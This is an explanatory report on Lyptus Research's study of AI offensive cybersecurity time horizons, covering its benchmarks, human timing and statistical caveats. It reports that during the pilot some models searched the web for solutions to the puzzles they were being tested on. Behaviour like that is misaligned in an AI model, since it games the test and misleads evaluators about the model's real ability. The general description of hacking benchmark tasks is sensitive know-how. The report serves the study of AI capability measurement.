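# Lyptus Research's measurement of AI offensive cyber capability and its 5.7-month doubling time

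## What Lyptus Research reported, and the terms needed to read it

In April 2026 Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney, published *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, a study of how well AI models can hack and how fast they are improving. The study gave each model a time horizon instead of the kind of score most AI tests use, such as the share of questions answered correctly. A model with a time horizon of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a human expert one hour. The study used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped establish how long such tasks take people.

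In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 452*, Clark quotes the group's summary of the result. The time horizon doubled every 9.8 months among frontier models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months among those released since 2024. The newest frontier models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had time horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, both above even the 5.7-month trend line. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

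### Who did the work

Lyptus is a very new organisation. Its founder, Sean Peters, spent twelve years as a software engineer and team lead in fields including radio astronomy and cultivated meat. Jack Payne, the study's first author, graduated in 2025, built the software that ran the tests and managed the work with the human experts. These details come from Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, a funding request it posted soon after the study. By then Lyptus had run out of money and had not yet registered as a charity, though Peters describes it as not-for-profit on Manifund, the grants platform that hosted the request. The security background came from a collaborator, Jeremy Miller, who had worked for over a decade at the training firm Offensive Security. Miller (2026) presented the joint work and the human study behind it in *Measuring AI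 Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, a talk at the NorthSec security conference.

The project cost about $70,000, most of it for salaries. Roughly $10,000 went to the participating experts, about $1,000 each, which limited how much of their time the study could use. Access to the models cost about another $10,000. The money came through two grants from Joel Becker, who works at METR, the research non-profit whose method Lyptus borrowed. In comments on the funding request, Becker called the time estimates reasonable and said that the write-up did not overclaim. But his best guess was that most recent models would saturate all the tasks, meaning they would succeed too often for the tasks to distinguish between them. This reservation deserves more weight than the praise, because Becker funded the work and it extends his employer's method. Peters replied that saturation would certainly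 happen at higher token budgets.

### Tasks, human time and time horizon

An offensive cyber task is a bounded exercise, with a checkable result, in finding or exploiting a security weakness or in a skill needed to do so. Tasks range from writing the right Unix shell command to exploiting a known flaw in real software. Lyptus drew on seven benchmarks, or collections of test tasks, to cover that range.

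The human time of a task, which serves as the measure of its difficulty, is how long a skilled person takes to complete it, or how long an expert estimates they would take. This person knows the field but is new to the specific problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people behind its own figures for software tasks to new hires or freelance contractors, who would need longer than someone already familiar with the project.

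Models tend to succeed at tasks with short human times and fail at those with long ones, but their success rate falls gradually, so an analyst can fit a curve that gives each model's probability of success at every human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that probability is 50%. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. In METR's first measurements, it was about one-fifth as long. "Time horizon" without a percentage means the 50% figure.

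Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 3.2 hours refers to how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works. METR finds that AI models are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete. A model with a time horizon of 3.2 hours can also fail at tasks that take an expert less time than that. For example, METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. On tasks with human times between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third of them and failed at every attempt on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remainder. The 50% success rate therefore depends partly on luck on a given task and partly on which tasks suit the model.

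In the passage that Clark quotes, Lyptus describes its top result as "roughly half a working day of professional offensive security work". That is a fair description of how long the tasks are, but it does not mean the model can take over half of a security professional's day, because a working day includes much that nobody could write up as a self-contained exercise with a checkable answer. Short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. A long task in this sense is one where each step depends on what the last one revealed.

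The figures are also much less precise than their decimals suggest. In a note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, was 4 hours and 49 minutes on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but according to the note, a difference of 10% is still hardly worth caring about. The six-minute difference between GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in the Lyptus study is about 3%, which is too small to justify ranking one above the other.

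A doubling of the time horizon is a doubling of human task time, which doesn't necessarily represent the same gain in skill each time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this against METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, by letting the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take whatever shape fitted best. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people several times longer were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each multiplication of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These were METR's tasks and not Lyptus's, so this pattern may appear at different task lengths for hacking, or not at all.

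### Frontier models and token budgets

A frontier model is one that was among the most capable when it was released. The study compares the best models of each period to track how capability changes over time, so GPT-2 counts as a frontier model even though it can do almost nothing by 2026 standards.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may process in a single attempt at a task, and a model that exhausts its budget has to stop. The headline figures are based on a budget of two million tokens per attempt. The Decoder reports that with a budget of ten million, the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A time horizon therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and 3.1 hours is not the limit of what GPT-5.3 Codex can do.

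### Where the method came from

Lyptus took its method from a paper about software, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025). The paper aimed to make AI progress easier to chart. New models soon reach the top of a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the scores on the two have no common unit. No single benchmark could sensibly compare GPT-2 with the far stronger models of 2024.

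The length of a task is measured by how long it takes a person. Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had used task length in estimating how much computing power transformative AI would need, and Richard Ngo had proposed rating AI systems by the time horizon over which they outperform most human experts at most tasks. Kwa and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement, using 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, with human times from one second to around 30 hours. Skilled people made over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The team ran 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on the tasks and fitted a success curve to each. The statistical method came from educational and psychological testing, where researchers normally estimate a question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues used human time as the measure of difficulty instead.

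The best models of early 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That was the first result of its kind, but it is now out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates from METR's later measurements that the time horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

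Peters soon tried the method on hacking, in a pilot that Peters (2025) described as a rough research note done mainly to learn. It found a doubling time of about 5 months and a time horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. The pilot ran each model only once per task, relied heavily on AI help to estimate the human times, and took all its longer tasks from hacking competitions. By November, Peters (2025) was planning a larger study, led by Payne, to fix these faults with repeated runs, professional time estimates and flaws in real software. Peters favored the method because policymakers can understand it. Few officials know how to interpret a benchmark score, Peters argued, but "a 6-minute offensive task half the time" needs no training to understand.

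The pilot and the full study found fairly similar growth rates but very different levels of capability. The increase from 6 minutes in 2025 to 3.2 hours in 2026 is 32-fold, or five doublings, but the models behind the two figures are less than a year apart. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a year would bring only slightly more than two doublings. Most of the gap probably reflects changes in tasks, time estimates and test conditions, so the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of progress.

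### From doubling time to yearly growth

The doubling time is the number of months in which the time horizon of the best models doubles along a fitted trend. A shorter doubling time means faster growth, which makes the figures slightly awkward to compare by eye. Yearly growth is easier to picture, and the conversion is simple:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A doubling time of 9.8 months gives an exponent of about 1.22, so the time horizon grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year. A doubling time of 5.7 months gives an exponent of about 2.11 and a yearly factor of about 4.3. METR's original doubling time of seven months gives a yearly factor of about 3.3.

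Projections from the Lyptus data depend heavily on whether the trend is measured from 2019, which gives the slower rate, or from 2024, which gives the faster one. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 5.5 and the faster rate by about 18.5. A horizon of 3.2 hours would therefore grow to about 17 hours at the slower rate and about 59 hours at the faster one.

The longer trend can be checked roughly by hand. Growth from GPT-2's 30 seconds to 3.2 hours is a factor of 384, or about eight and a half doublings. Over seven years, that is one doubling every ten months or slightly less. This calculation uses only the first and last models, while the fitted trend uses all the frontier models, but it shows what a doubling time means.

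### The measurement in order

Lyptus first gathered hacking tasks with checkable results and assigned a human time to each, with the help of the ten professionals. It ran the models on the tasks within a token budget and recorded which attempts succeeded. It then fitted a success curve to each model's results and took the human time at which the curve predicts 50% success as that model's time horizon. Finally, it plotted the frontier models' time horizons against their release dates and fitted two trend lines, one starting in 2019 and one in 2024. It calculated a doubling time from the slope of each line.

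## Which hacking tasks were used

Fitting a success curve requires both passes and failures. If a model fails every task, its time horizon could be anywhere below the shortest task, and if it passes every task, its horizon could be anywhere above the longest. Lyptus wanted to put GPT-2, with a time horizon of 30 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 3.2 hours, on the same chart, so it needed tasks that take people from a few seconds to most of a working day, with many in between.

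The weakest models are hard to test. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue the text they receive, and in the 2025 pilot Peters entered a zero for both on every hacking-competition puzzle. All the pilot's measurements of these two models came from one-line commands. Without very short tasks, there would have been nothing to measure in the early years of the trend.

### The seven benchmarks

The seven benchmarks, which Clark lists, contain over 2,000 tasks between them, so the study's 291 are a selection.

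| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What counts as a pass | Human times in the study | Tasks available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Write or complete a short terminal command | An AI grader accepts the command as equivalent to the answer | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes | 200 |
| NL2Bash | Turn a plain-English request into a command | The same | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes | 162 in the pilot |
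| InterCode-CTF | Solve a beginner's competition puzzle | The model submits the right flag | 4.5 to 41 minutes | 100 |
| NYU CTF | Solve a university competition puzzle | The same | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours | 200 |
| Cybench | Solve a professional-level competition puzzle | The same | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours | 40 |
| CVE-Bench | Attack a web application through a real flaw | A grading program detects one of eight kinds of damage or access | 2.4 to 4.6 hours | 40 |
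| CyberGym | Write an input that triggers a real flaw | The input crashes the old version of the program and not the repaired one | 2.8 to 6.5 hours | 1,507 |

The human times in the table come from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the study, and may not cover the extremes. Cybench's hardest puzzle took the fastest team 25 hours in competition, but the summary's range for Cybench stops at 6.3 hours. Lyptus may have dropped that puzzle or given it a shorter human time, or the ranges may leave out outliers.

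Peters wrote CyBashBench for the pilot to fill a gap in very short tasks. Some items call for a whole command, others for a missing word or the last step of a sequence, and some are multiple choice. Peters kept to commands that security experts type often, because speed on a task of a few seconds depends mostly on habit. The multiple-choice items have four options, so a model that guesses will pass a quarter of them. This could matter for GPT-2, whose time horizon falls in this range. NL2Bash has less to do with security, but Peters included it so that the short tasks would not all come from one author. Its answers can't be checked for an exact match because different commands can do the same job. In the pilot, OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether each answer would work, though Peters warned that it might sometimes be wrong.

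The next three benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, in which a competitor exploits a security weakness to recover a hidden string, the flag. InterCode-CTF's puzzles come from picoCTF, a learning platform for high school students. NYU CTF's come from CSAW, a university contest, and date from 2011 to 2023. Peters found many of the NYU CTF puzzles difficult even for experts. Cybench has 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions.

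One fairly typical puzzle, from NYU, contains a program that encrypts text with RC4, an old cipher that mixes the text with a stream of random-looking numbers. A subtle bug in this version makes the stream decay until it is almost all zeros, and mixing text with zeros leaves it readable. The solver has to work out how the program operates, spot the small error and work out its effect.

CVE-Bench and CyberGym use flaws found in real software. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds 40 vulnerable web applications inside a sealed test environment. All the flaws appeared in the US government's public database in May and June 2024 with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. The model passes if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading a secret table in the database, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. It receives the public description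 of the flaw in the "one-day" setting and has to find a flaw by itself in the "zero-day" setting.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is far larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. In the main version of the task, the model receives the program's code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The typical codebase has over 1,100 files and nearly 390,000 lines, while the typical repair changes seven lines. Running the input on both versions of the program makes the check strict, because an input that also crashes the repaired version must have hit something other than the intended flaw.

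### Competition puzzles or real flaws

Competition puzzles suit this kind of measurement. The submitted flag is either right or wrong, each puzzle is meant to be solvable, and competitions sometimes record how quickly teams solved them. A researcher can run hundreds of puzzles without deciding what counts as a successful attack. But unlike a real attacker, the solver knows that there is a weakness to find and that it leads to a flag. Wang and colleagues object that the puzzles' idealised settings often lack the complexity of real software.

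Peters had the same worry about the pilot, whose longer tasks were all capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. The strongest models' time horizons depend most on the longer tasks, so the pilot could not separate general hacking skill from skill at long CTF puzzles. Lyptus added CVE-Bench and CyberGym to fix this.

The evidence is mixed on how well puzzle-solving methods carry over to real flaws. Zhu and colleagues tested several kinds of agent software on CVE-Bench, all running GPT-4o. With a description of the flaw and five attempts, the agent built for Cybench's puzzles succeeded on 2.5% of tasks, while a team of specialised agents succeeded on 13%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the Cybench agent suits tasks with a clear target, whereas an agent attacking a web application has to explore it. But the team of agents also had special instructions for using an automatic attack tool, which accounts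 for part of its lead. On CyberGym, Wang and colleagues compared two agents built for puzzles with two general coding agents, all running GPT-4.1, and found similar success rates. Both experiments used models that were weak by 2026 standards.

Turning real flaws into tasks also takes a lot of work. The CVE-Bench team spent between 5 and 24 hours setting up each vulnerable application and reproducing the attack on it. CyberGym could grow much larger because OSS-Fuzz had already stored a crashing input for every flaw, and software could do most of the sorting.

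### Leaked solutions, look-ups and broken tasks

Competitors often publish write-ups of the puzzles they have solved, and AI developers train their models on text from the internet. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of the pilot's tasks were in the training data of many of the models. He cited research in which such contamination raised scores by up to 14 percentage points on some tasks and not at all on others. A model that has memorized a solution will pass a task far beyond its real ability, which raises its time horizon. The solutions are more likely to be in the training data of recent models than of older ones, so contamination could also make the trend look steeper than it is.

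One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's results on older and newer tasks. Wang and colleagues split CyberGym's flaws by whether they became public before or after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% and 5.6%. Contamination would produce a gap in that direction, but so could chance, easily. None of the four models tested showed a statistically significant difference. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because the newer groups held between 88 and 142 flaws and the models solved few of them, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. CyberGym's newest flaws date from April 2025, so the comparison can't be made for models with more recent training data.

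A model can also look up the answer during the test. Several times in the pilot, Peters caught models searching the web for write-ups of the puzzle they were working on, and had to restrict their network access. This cheating is easier to detect than contamination because the searches appear in the run's log. Detecting it requires someone to read the logs, and Peters included log review in the plan for the larger study.

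Models sometimes find a legitimate shortcut too. In one CVE-Bench task, Zhu and colleagues gave an agent a description of a flaw in a payroll system, but the agent found an easier flaw in the login form and got in as administrator. The pass was fair in a sense, because the agent did break into the application. But if the task's human time refers to the harder flaw, the model gets credit on the success curve for longer work than it did.

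Broken tasks usually make models look less capable than they are. Peters found that some tasks in existing benchmarks were impossible to solve, and in the results an impossible task looks just like a very hard one. One sign of an impossible task is that strong models fail it but solve others that should be harder. A more direct test is to run a known solution. CVE-Bench and CyberGym both used this check, but it misses some faults, since a task with a working solution may still have a description too vague for anyone to know what to do.

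Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of CyberGym's flaw descriptions are not specific enough. The estimate comes from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its review of the public evidence on the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models. CyberGym's creators had checked 300 items by hand and found that their filter for uninformative descriptions was 96% precise, which suggests a similar share of bad items.

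An error of this size has little effect on a 50% time horizon. If 5% of tasks are impossible, a model that passes half of all tasks passes about 53% of the solvable ones. The effect is larger near the top of the scale, where a model that solved every solvable task would score 95% and wrongly appear to have room for improvement.

Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym has a second, possibly more serious fault. The instructions do not make it very clear that the model must trigger the described flaw and no other. Anthropic reports that frontier models produce some crash at least 95% of the time when any crash counts. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be successful attacks on the wrong flaw. This also happened in the original tests, where Wang and colleagues counted 759 inputs that crashed the repaired version of the program. A few of these exposed previously unreported flaws but still failed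 the task.

*CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, reports that a later audit found faults in how the original version of CVE-Bench judged success. Version 2.0 corrected them. Version 2.1 stopped counting the upload of an arbitrary file as a successful attack and required the model to run code on the server instead. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a 90% success rate for GPT-5.3 Codex, but it used 34 tasks from the original version.

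### Saturation

Cybench quickly became too easy for the best models. When it appeared in 2024, no agent could solve a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in its post *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered both Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated by Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model released around the time of the Lyptus study.

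Once models solve nearly every task, too few failures remain to fit a success curve reliably. If the longest tasks take about 6.8 hours, according to the web summary, the set could still include tasks on both sides of a 3.2-hour time horizon, but not many hours above it. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the frontier would pass 6.8 hours only about six months after Claude Opus 4.6. The 10.5 hours that The Decoder reports for GPT-5.3 Codex with the larger token budget would already be outside the range, so it would be an extrapolation from shorter tasks and deserve less confidence than the 3.1-hour figure.

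Published scores on the two real-flaw benchmarks are also higher than the time horizons suggest. Epoch AI lists a score of 74% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the full CyberGym benchmark, but a model with a time horizon of 3.2 hours should fail most of the CyberGym tasks in the study, which all have human times of at least 2.8 hours. OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3 Codex on CVE-Bench, where tasks take experts 2.4 to 4.6 hours and the model should pass roughly half. Different test conditions probably explain much of the gap, and CVE-Bench's lenient grading may explain some. These tasks may also be easier for AI models than other tasks that take humans as long.

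### Length and kind of task change together

The last possibility is a problem for the whole method, which treats human time as the only thing that makes one task harder than another. In this set, the kind of task changes with its length. According to the summary's figures, every task under 4.5 minutes is a terminal command, those between 18 and 35 minutes are all beginners' puzzles, and real flaws appear only from 2.4 hours. The grading also changes, from an AI model's judgement for the shortest tasks to flags and crashes for the longest.

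So when the time horizon rises from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from an ability to carry out longer work. Models may also have become better at the particular skills that the long tasks happen to require, such as reading large codebases, and the doubling time doesn't separate the two. A developer who trained a model heavily on finding memory errors in C programs would raise its time horizon, even if the model became no better at other tasks that take an expert three hours.

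Fitting a trend to the three CTF benchmarks alone would provide a partial check. They share a format and a scoring rule, so the kind of task would stay roughly constant, and their tasks range from 4.5 minutes to 6.8 hours. The trend would provide little information about the earliest models, which could not solve any of these tasks.

### What the tasks leave out

The web summary limits the study's relevance to "bounded and verifiable offensive subtasks", and the benchmarks fit that description. A CyberGym task, for example, ends when the target program crashes. Turning a crash into control of a computer is a separate and often difficult job, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. CyberGym also covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs.

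CyberGym's main task also skips much of the search for a flaw, since the description given to the model usually includes the flaw's type and approximate location. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E*, covers everything from finding a flaw to repairing it, with 920 flaws in 139 projects, but it was not among the seven benchmarks Lyptus used.

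None of the seven includes a defended network, where staff and monitoring software may notice an intruder and respond. A model can therefore act conspicuously without being caught, and can try again after each failure until its budget runs out. None includes a campaign lasting weeks, in which an attacker has to keep access to a network and decide where to go next with incomplete information. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* criticises traditional benchmarks for missing this uncertainty and the way each step depends on earlier ones. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks such as the 32-step corporate attack in UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, are closer to such campaigns. The tasks also don't involve social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files, so a model's ability to write a convincing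 email has no effect on its time horizon.

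## How long the tasks take human experts

The human times are probably the weakest part of the measurement, because skilled people are expensive to hire. Peters worked on the problem twice, in 2025 with almost no money and in 2026 with ten security professionals.

### The 2025 pilot

Peters published the pilot in July 2025 and paid for it personally. It covered 552 tasks from five of the seven benchmarks that Lyptus later used. The last column of the table gives the 2026 study's human times for the same benchmarks, taken from the unsigned web summary.

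| Benchmark | Tasks in the pilot | Human times in the pilot | Where the pilot's times came from | Human times in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Peters's estimates, after timing some tasks by hand | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates with AI help | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates with AI help | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
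| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates with AI help | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | First-blood times | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Apart from the few terminal commands that Peters timed, only the 40 Cybench puzzles, 7% of the tasks, had times from people who had solved them. For most of the rest, Peters estimated a few solving times by hand, asked Claude 4 Opus to estimate more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters, who is not a security professional, relied more heavily on the AI as the tasks grew longer and more complex. Peters had originally hoped to collect solving times from the websites of old competitions, but most of the pages had disappeared or no longer opened, and the creators of the CTF datasets did not reply to messages.

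Using AI to help estimate human times could bias the estimates. A language model might give a task a short estimate because language models can solve it easily. The estimated human times would then partly reflect how hard the tasks are for AI, and the success curves would fit better than they should. Peters could not rule this out in the pilot, which had no independent human times for most tasks.

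Each model attempted each task once, with a limit on how many commands it could run. The best models had a time horizon of about six minutes, and the time horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019. The trend line accounted for 94% of the variation in the logarithms of the time horizons (R² = 0.94). This fit is less impressive than it sounds because the line was fitted to only seven models, with none between March 2022 and June 2024, and almost any steep growth over more than five years will lie fairly close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

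The ranking of individual models was less reliable. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small and cheap model, came out slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters found no grading errors in the logs and thought chance was the most likely explanation, since models had only one attempt per task and few tasks were longer than ten minutes. Peters (2025) posted the pilot on the forum LessWrong, and a commenter there was not surprised by the result, because o4-mini equals or beats o3 on most science and mathematics benchmarks.

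Six minutes was about a tenth of the time horizon that METR had found for software tasks. Peters offered two explanations: an attacker often has to explore for a long time with little feedback, and a single wrong step can ruin an exploit without showing what went wrong. The gap could also come from the human times, because if the people behind them were unusually fast, every task and every model's time horizon would look shorter than it was.

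### First-blood times

A first-blood time is how long the fastest team in a competition took to solve a puzzle. *Cybench* (2024) calls this the "first solve time". These times have a major advantage over estimates because a team actually solved the puzzle that fast.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that a first-blood time is the fastest group's time, while the method requires the time a typical expert would take. Peters agreed and added that first-blood times had also been the main reference for the other CTF estimates, so they could be a significant reason why the pilot's time horizons were so much lower than METR's.

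The size of the error depends partly on how many teams took part, because the same puzzle would have a shorter first-blood time in a bigger competition. Seventeen of Cybench's 40 puzzles come from a competition with 4,493 teams. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled teams attempt a puzzle and about two-thirds of them finish within a factor of two of the median time. If their times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest team would finish in about a ninth of the median time. This is only an illustration, since real teams differ in skill and many never attempt a given puzzle, but it shows that a tenfold gap between the fastest team and a typical solver is quite possible.

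A team's recorded time can be shorter or longer than one person would need. Several people may work on one puzzle at once, which shortens the time, but a team may also solve other puzzles first while the clock runs. The time also depends on what the team already knows. In one Cybench puzzle, the solver has to make a key-storage service treat a new key as one it already holds, using a pair of inputs that other people had already published. The first team took about 7.5 hours, and a team that already knew of the pair might have needed far less.

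### The ten-expert study

In November 2025 Peters planned to replace the AI-assisted times with estimates from a paid security expert, checked against first-blood times where these existed. In a grant proposal from the same period, *Evaluating Model Attack Selection and Offensive Cyber Horizons*, Peters budgeted $3,000 to $4,000 for specialist contractors of all kinds, but the experts ended up costing about $10,000.

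Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered experts up to $100 an hour or the option to volunteer. Lyptus wanted at least 6 to 12 hours from each person, and 30 or more from those whose skills were a strong match. It promised tasks suited to each person's skills, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). This matching makes sense because a web applications specialist who struggled with an encryption puzzle would take far longer than an expert in encryption.

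Applications closed on 15 March 2026, and Clark was discussing the results on 6 April, so anyone who joined near the deadline had at most about three weeks.

Miller describes a study in which both people and models attempted tasks of increasing length, so at least some of the human times came from real attempts. Clark refers to "completion transcripts and time estimates calibrated by" the experts. Neither Clark nor The Decoder names the experts or their employers, or reports how many tasks the experts completed and how many they only estimated.

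Most of the human times for Lyptus's longer tasks are very likely estimates, and few of those tasks can have had more than one timed attempt. The $10,000 would buy 100 hours of work at $100 an hour, or 200 hours at $50, though volunteers may have added more. A single attempt at each of 40 three-hour tasks would take 120 hours. By comparison, METR's first study drew on more than 2,500 hours of human attempts.

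"Calibrated" suggests that the experts' work was used to correct time estimates first made by another method. Usually, experts complete some of the tasks, and the analyst compares their actual times with the estimates and adjusts the remaining estimates to match. If the experts take twice as long as estimated on tasks of every length, the analyst doubles every estimate, but if the gap widens on longer tasks, the correction has to grow with length. The correction is reliable only if the tasks the experts completed resemble the others, so one based on 20-minute puzzles may be wrong for a five-hour attack on real software.

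The new human times differ a lot from the pilot's. The time for the longest InterCode-CTF puzzle rose from 10 minutes to 41, and the time for the shortest NYU CTF puzzle rose from 2 minutes to 35, while the time for the longest NYU puzzle hardly changed. Part of the difference must come from task selection, since the 2026 study used only some of the tasks. But the easier puzzles' times rose as one would expect if the pilot had compared ordinary experts with competition winners.

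### Measured and estimated times elsewhere

Like Lyptus, METR and AISI rely on estimates for some of their tasks. METR has much more data than Lyptus but still lacks usable measurements for 29% of its 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. It uses an expert's estimate for those tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and has expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

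The longest tasks have the fewest measurements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reuses METR's data, counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's current collection, only five of which have measured times. AISI has six tasks of that length and only a few human attempts at them. These tasks also matter most for the newest models, because a time horizon of several hours depends mainly on results on tasks of about that length.

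METR typically has about four people attempt a task. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so times of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, rather than the two and a half an ordinary average would give. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, as when one person takes twice as long as another, and it also predicts the models' results better than an ordinary average does.

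Discarding the failures is harder to defend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give a justification in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later version of the paper that introduced METR's method. They say many people failed because they lacked the right expertise, or gave up when they were bored or interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or quit for a task that was more likely to earn a bonus. Failures like these reveal little about how hard a task is for a model.

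But the people who succeed are often the fast ones, so the human time comes out too short. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that they may be underestimating how quickly the models improve. Using the same method as for models, they also calculated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for the human participants, although METR was paying people to spend up to eight hours on a task.

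Neither Clark nor The Decoder describes how Lyptus handled failed attempts. If an expert gave up after four hours, Lyptus could have discarded the attempt, counted the task as taking more than four hours, or asked the expert how much longer it would have taken. Each choice gives a different human time, and with only ten experts, one person's failures could affect several tasks.

The measured time for a task also depends on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'. In security, someone who has spent years attacking one kind of software might likewise finish in minutes what takes another professional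 hours. A horizon of 3.2 hours is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of which kind of expert it refers to.

### What timing errors do to the result

The damage depends on whether the errors are the same for short and long tasks. In the method that Lyptus took from METR, the success curve for a model with time horizon h is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time of the task and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%.

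Suppose first that every recorded human time is wrong by the same factor k:

recorded time = k × t

If every recorded time is k times the true human time, a model that passes half of the tasks that truly take h hours has a recorded time horizon of k × h hours. For example, if all the recorded times are twice as long as they should be, a true horizon of 1.6 hours appears as 3.2 hours. Every model's horizon is multiplied by the same factor, so the growth from one model to the next is unchanged and the doubling time stays at 5.7 months. Similarly, if the fastest competitors were always ten times as fast as typical experts, using their times throughout would divide every horizon by ten without changing the trend.

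Now suppose that the error changes with the length of the task:

recorded time = k × t^g

When g is below 1, the recorded times are squeezed together. Long tasks appear too short compared with short ones. When g is above 1, they are spread too far apart. The recorded time horizon becomes k × h^g, and taking logarithms gives

log₂(recorded horizon) = log₂ k + g × log₂ h

If the true horizon h doubles every D months, log₂ h rises by 1/D each month and log₂ of the recorded horizon rises by g/D, so the recorded doubling time is D ÷ g. With g = 0.9, a true doubling time of 5.7 months would be recorded as 6.3 months. If 5.7 months is instead the recorded figure, the true doubling time is 5.1 months.

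An error of this size would be easy to miss. If g = 0.9 and the five-second tasks are timed correctly, a task that really takes 6.8 hours would be recorded as taking about 2.9 hours, and experts could easily disagree by that much about a long task. A high R² would not rule out the error either. The factor k shifts the logarithms of the times and g rescales them, but neither changes how closely the points follow a straight line.

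Both kinds of distortion occur in METR's work. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look longer than they are, while discarding failed attempts makes long tasks look shorter. Both effects push g below 1, which would make the measured growth too slow.

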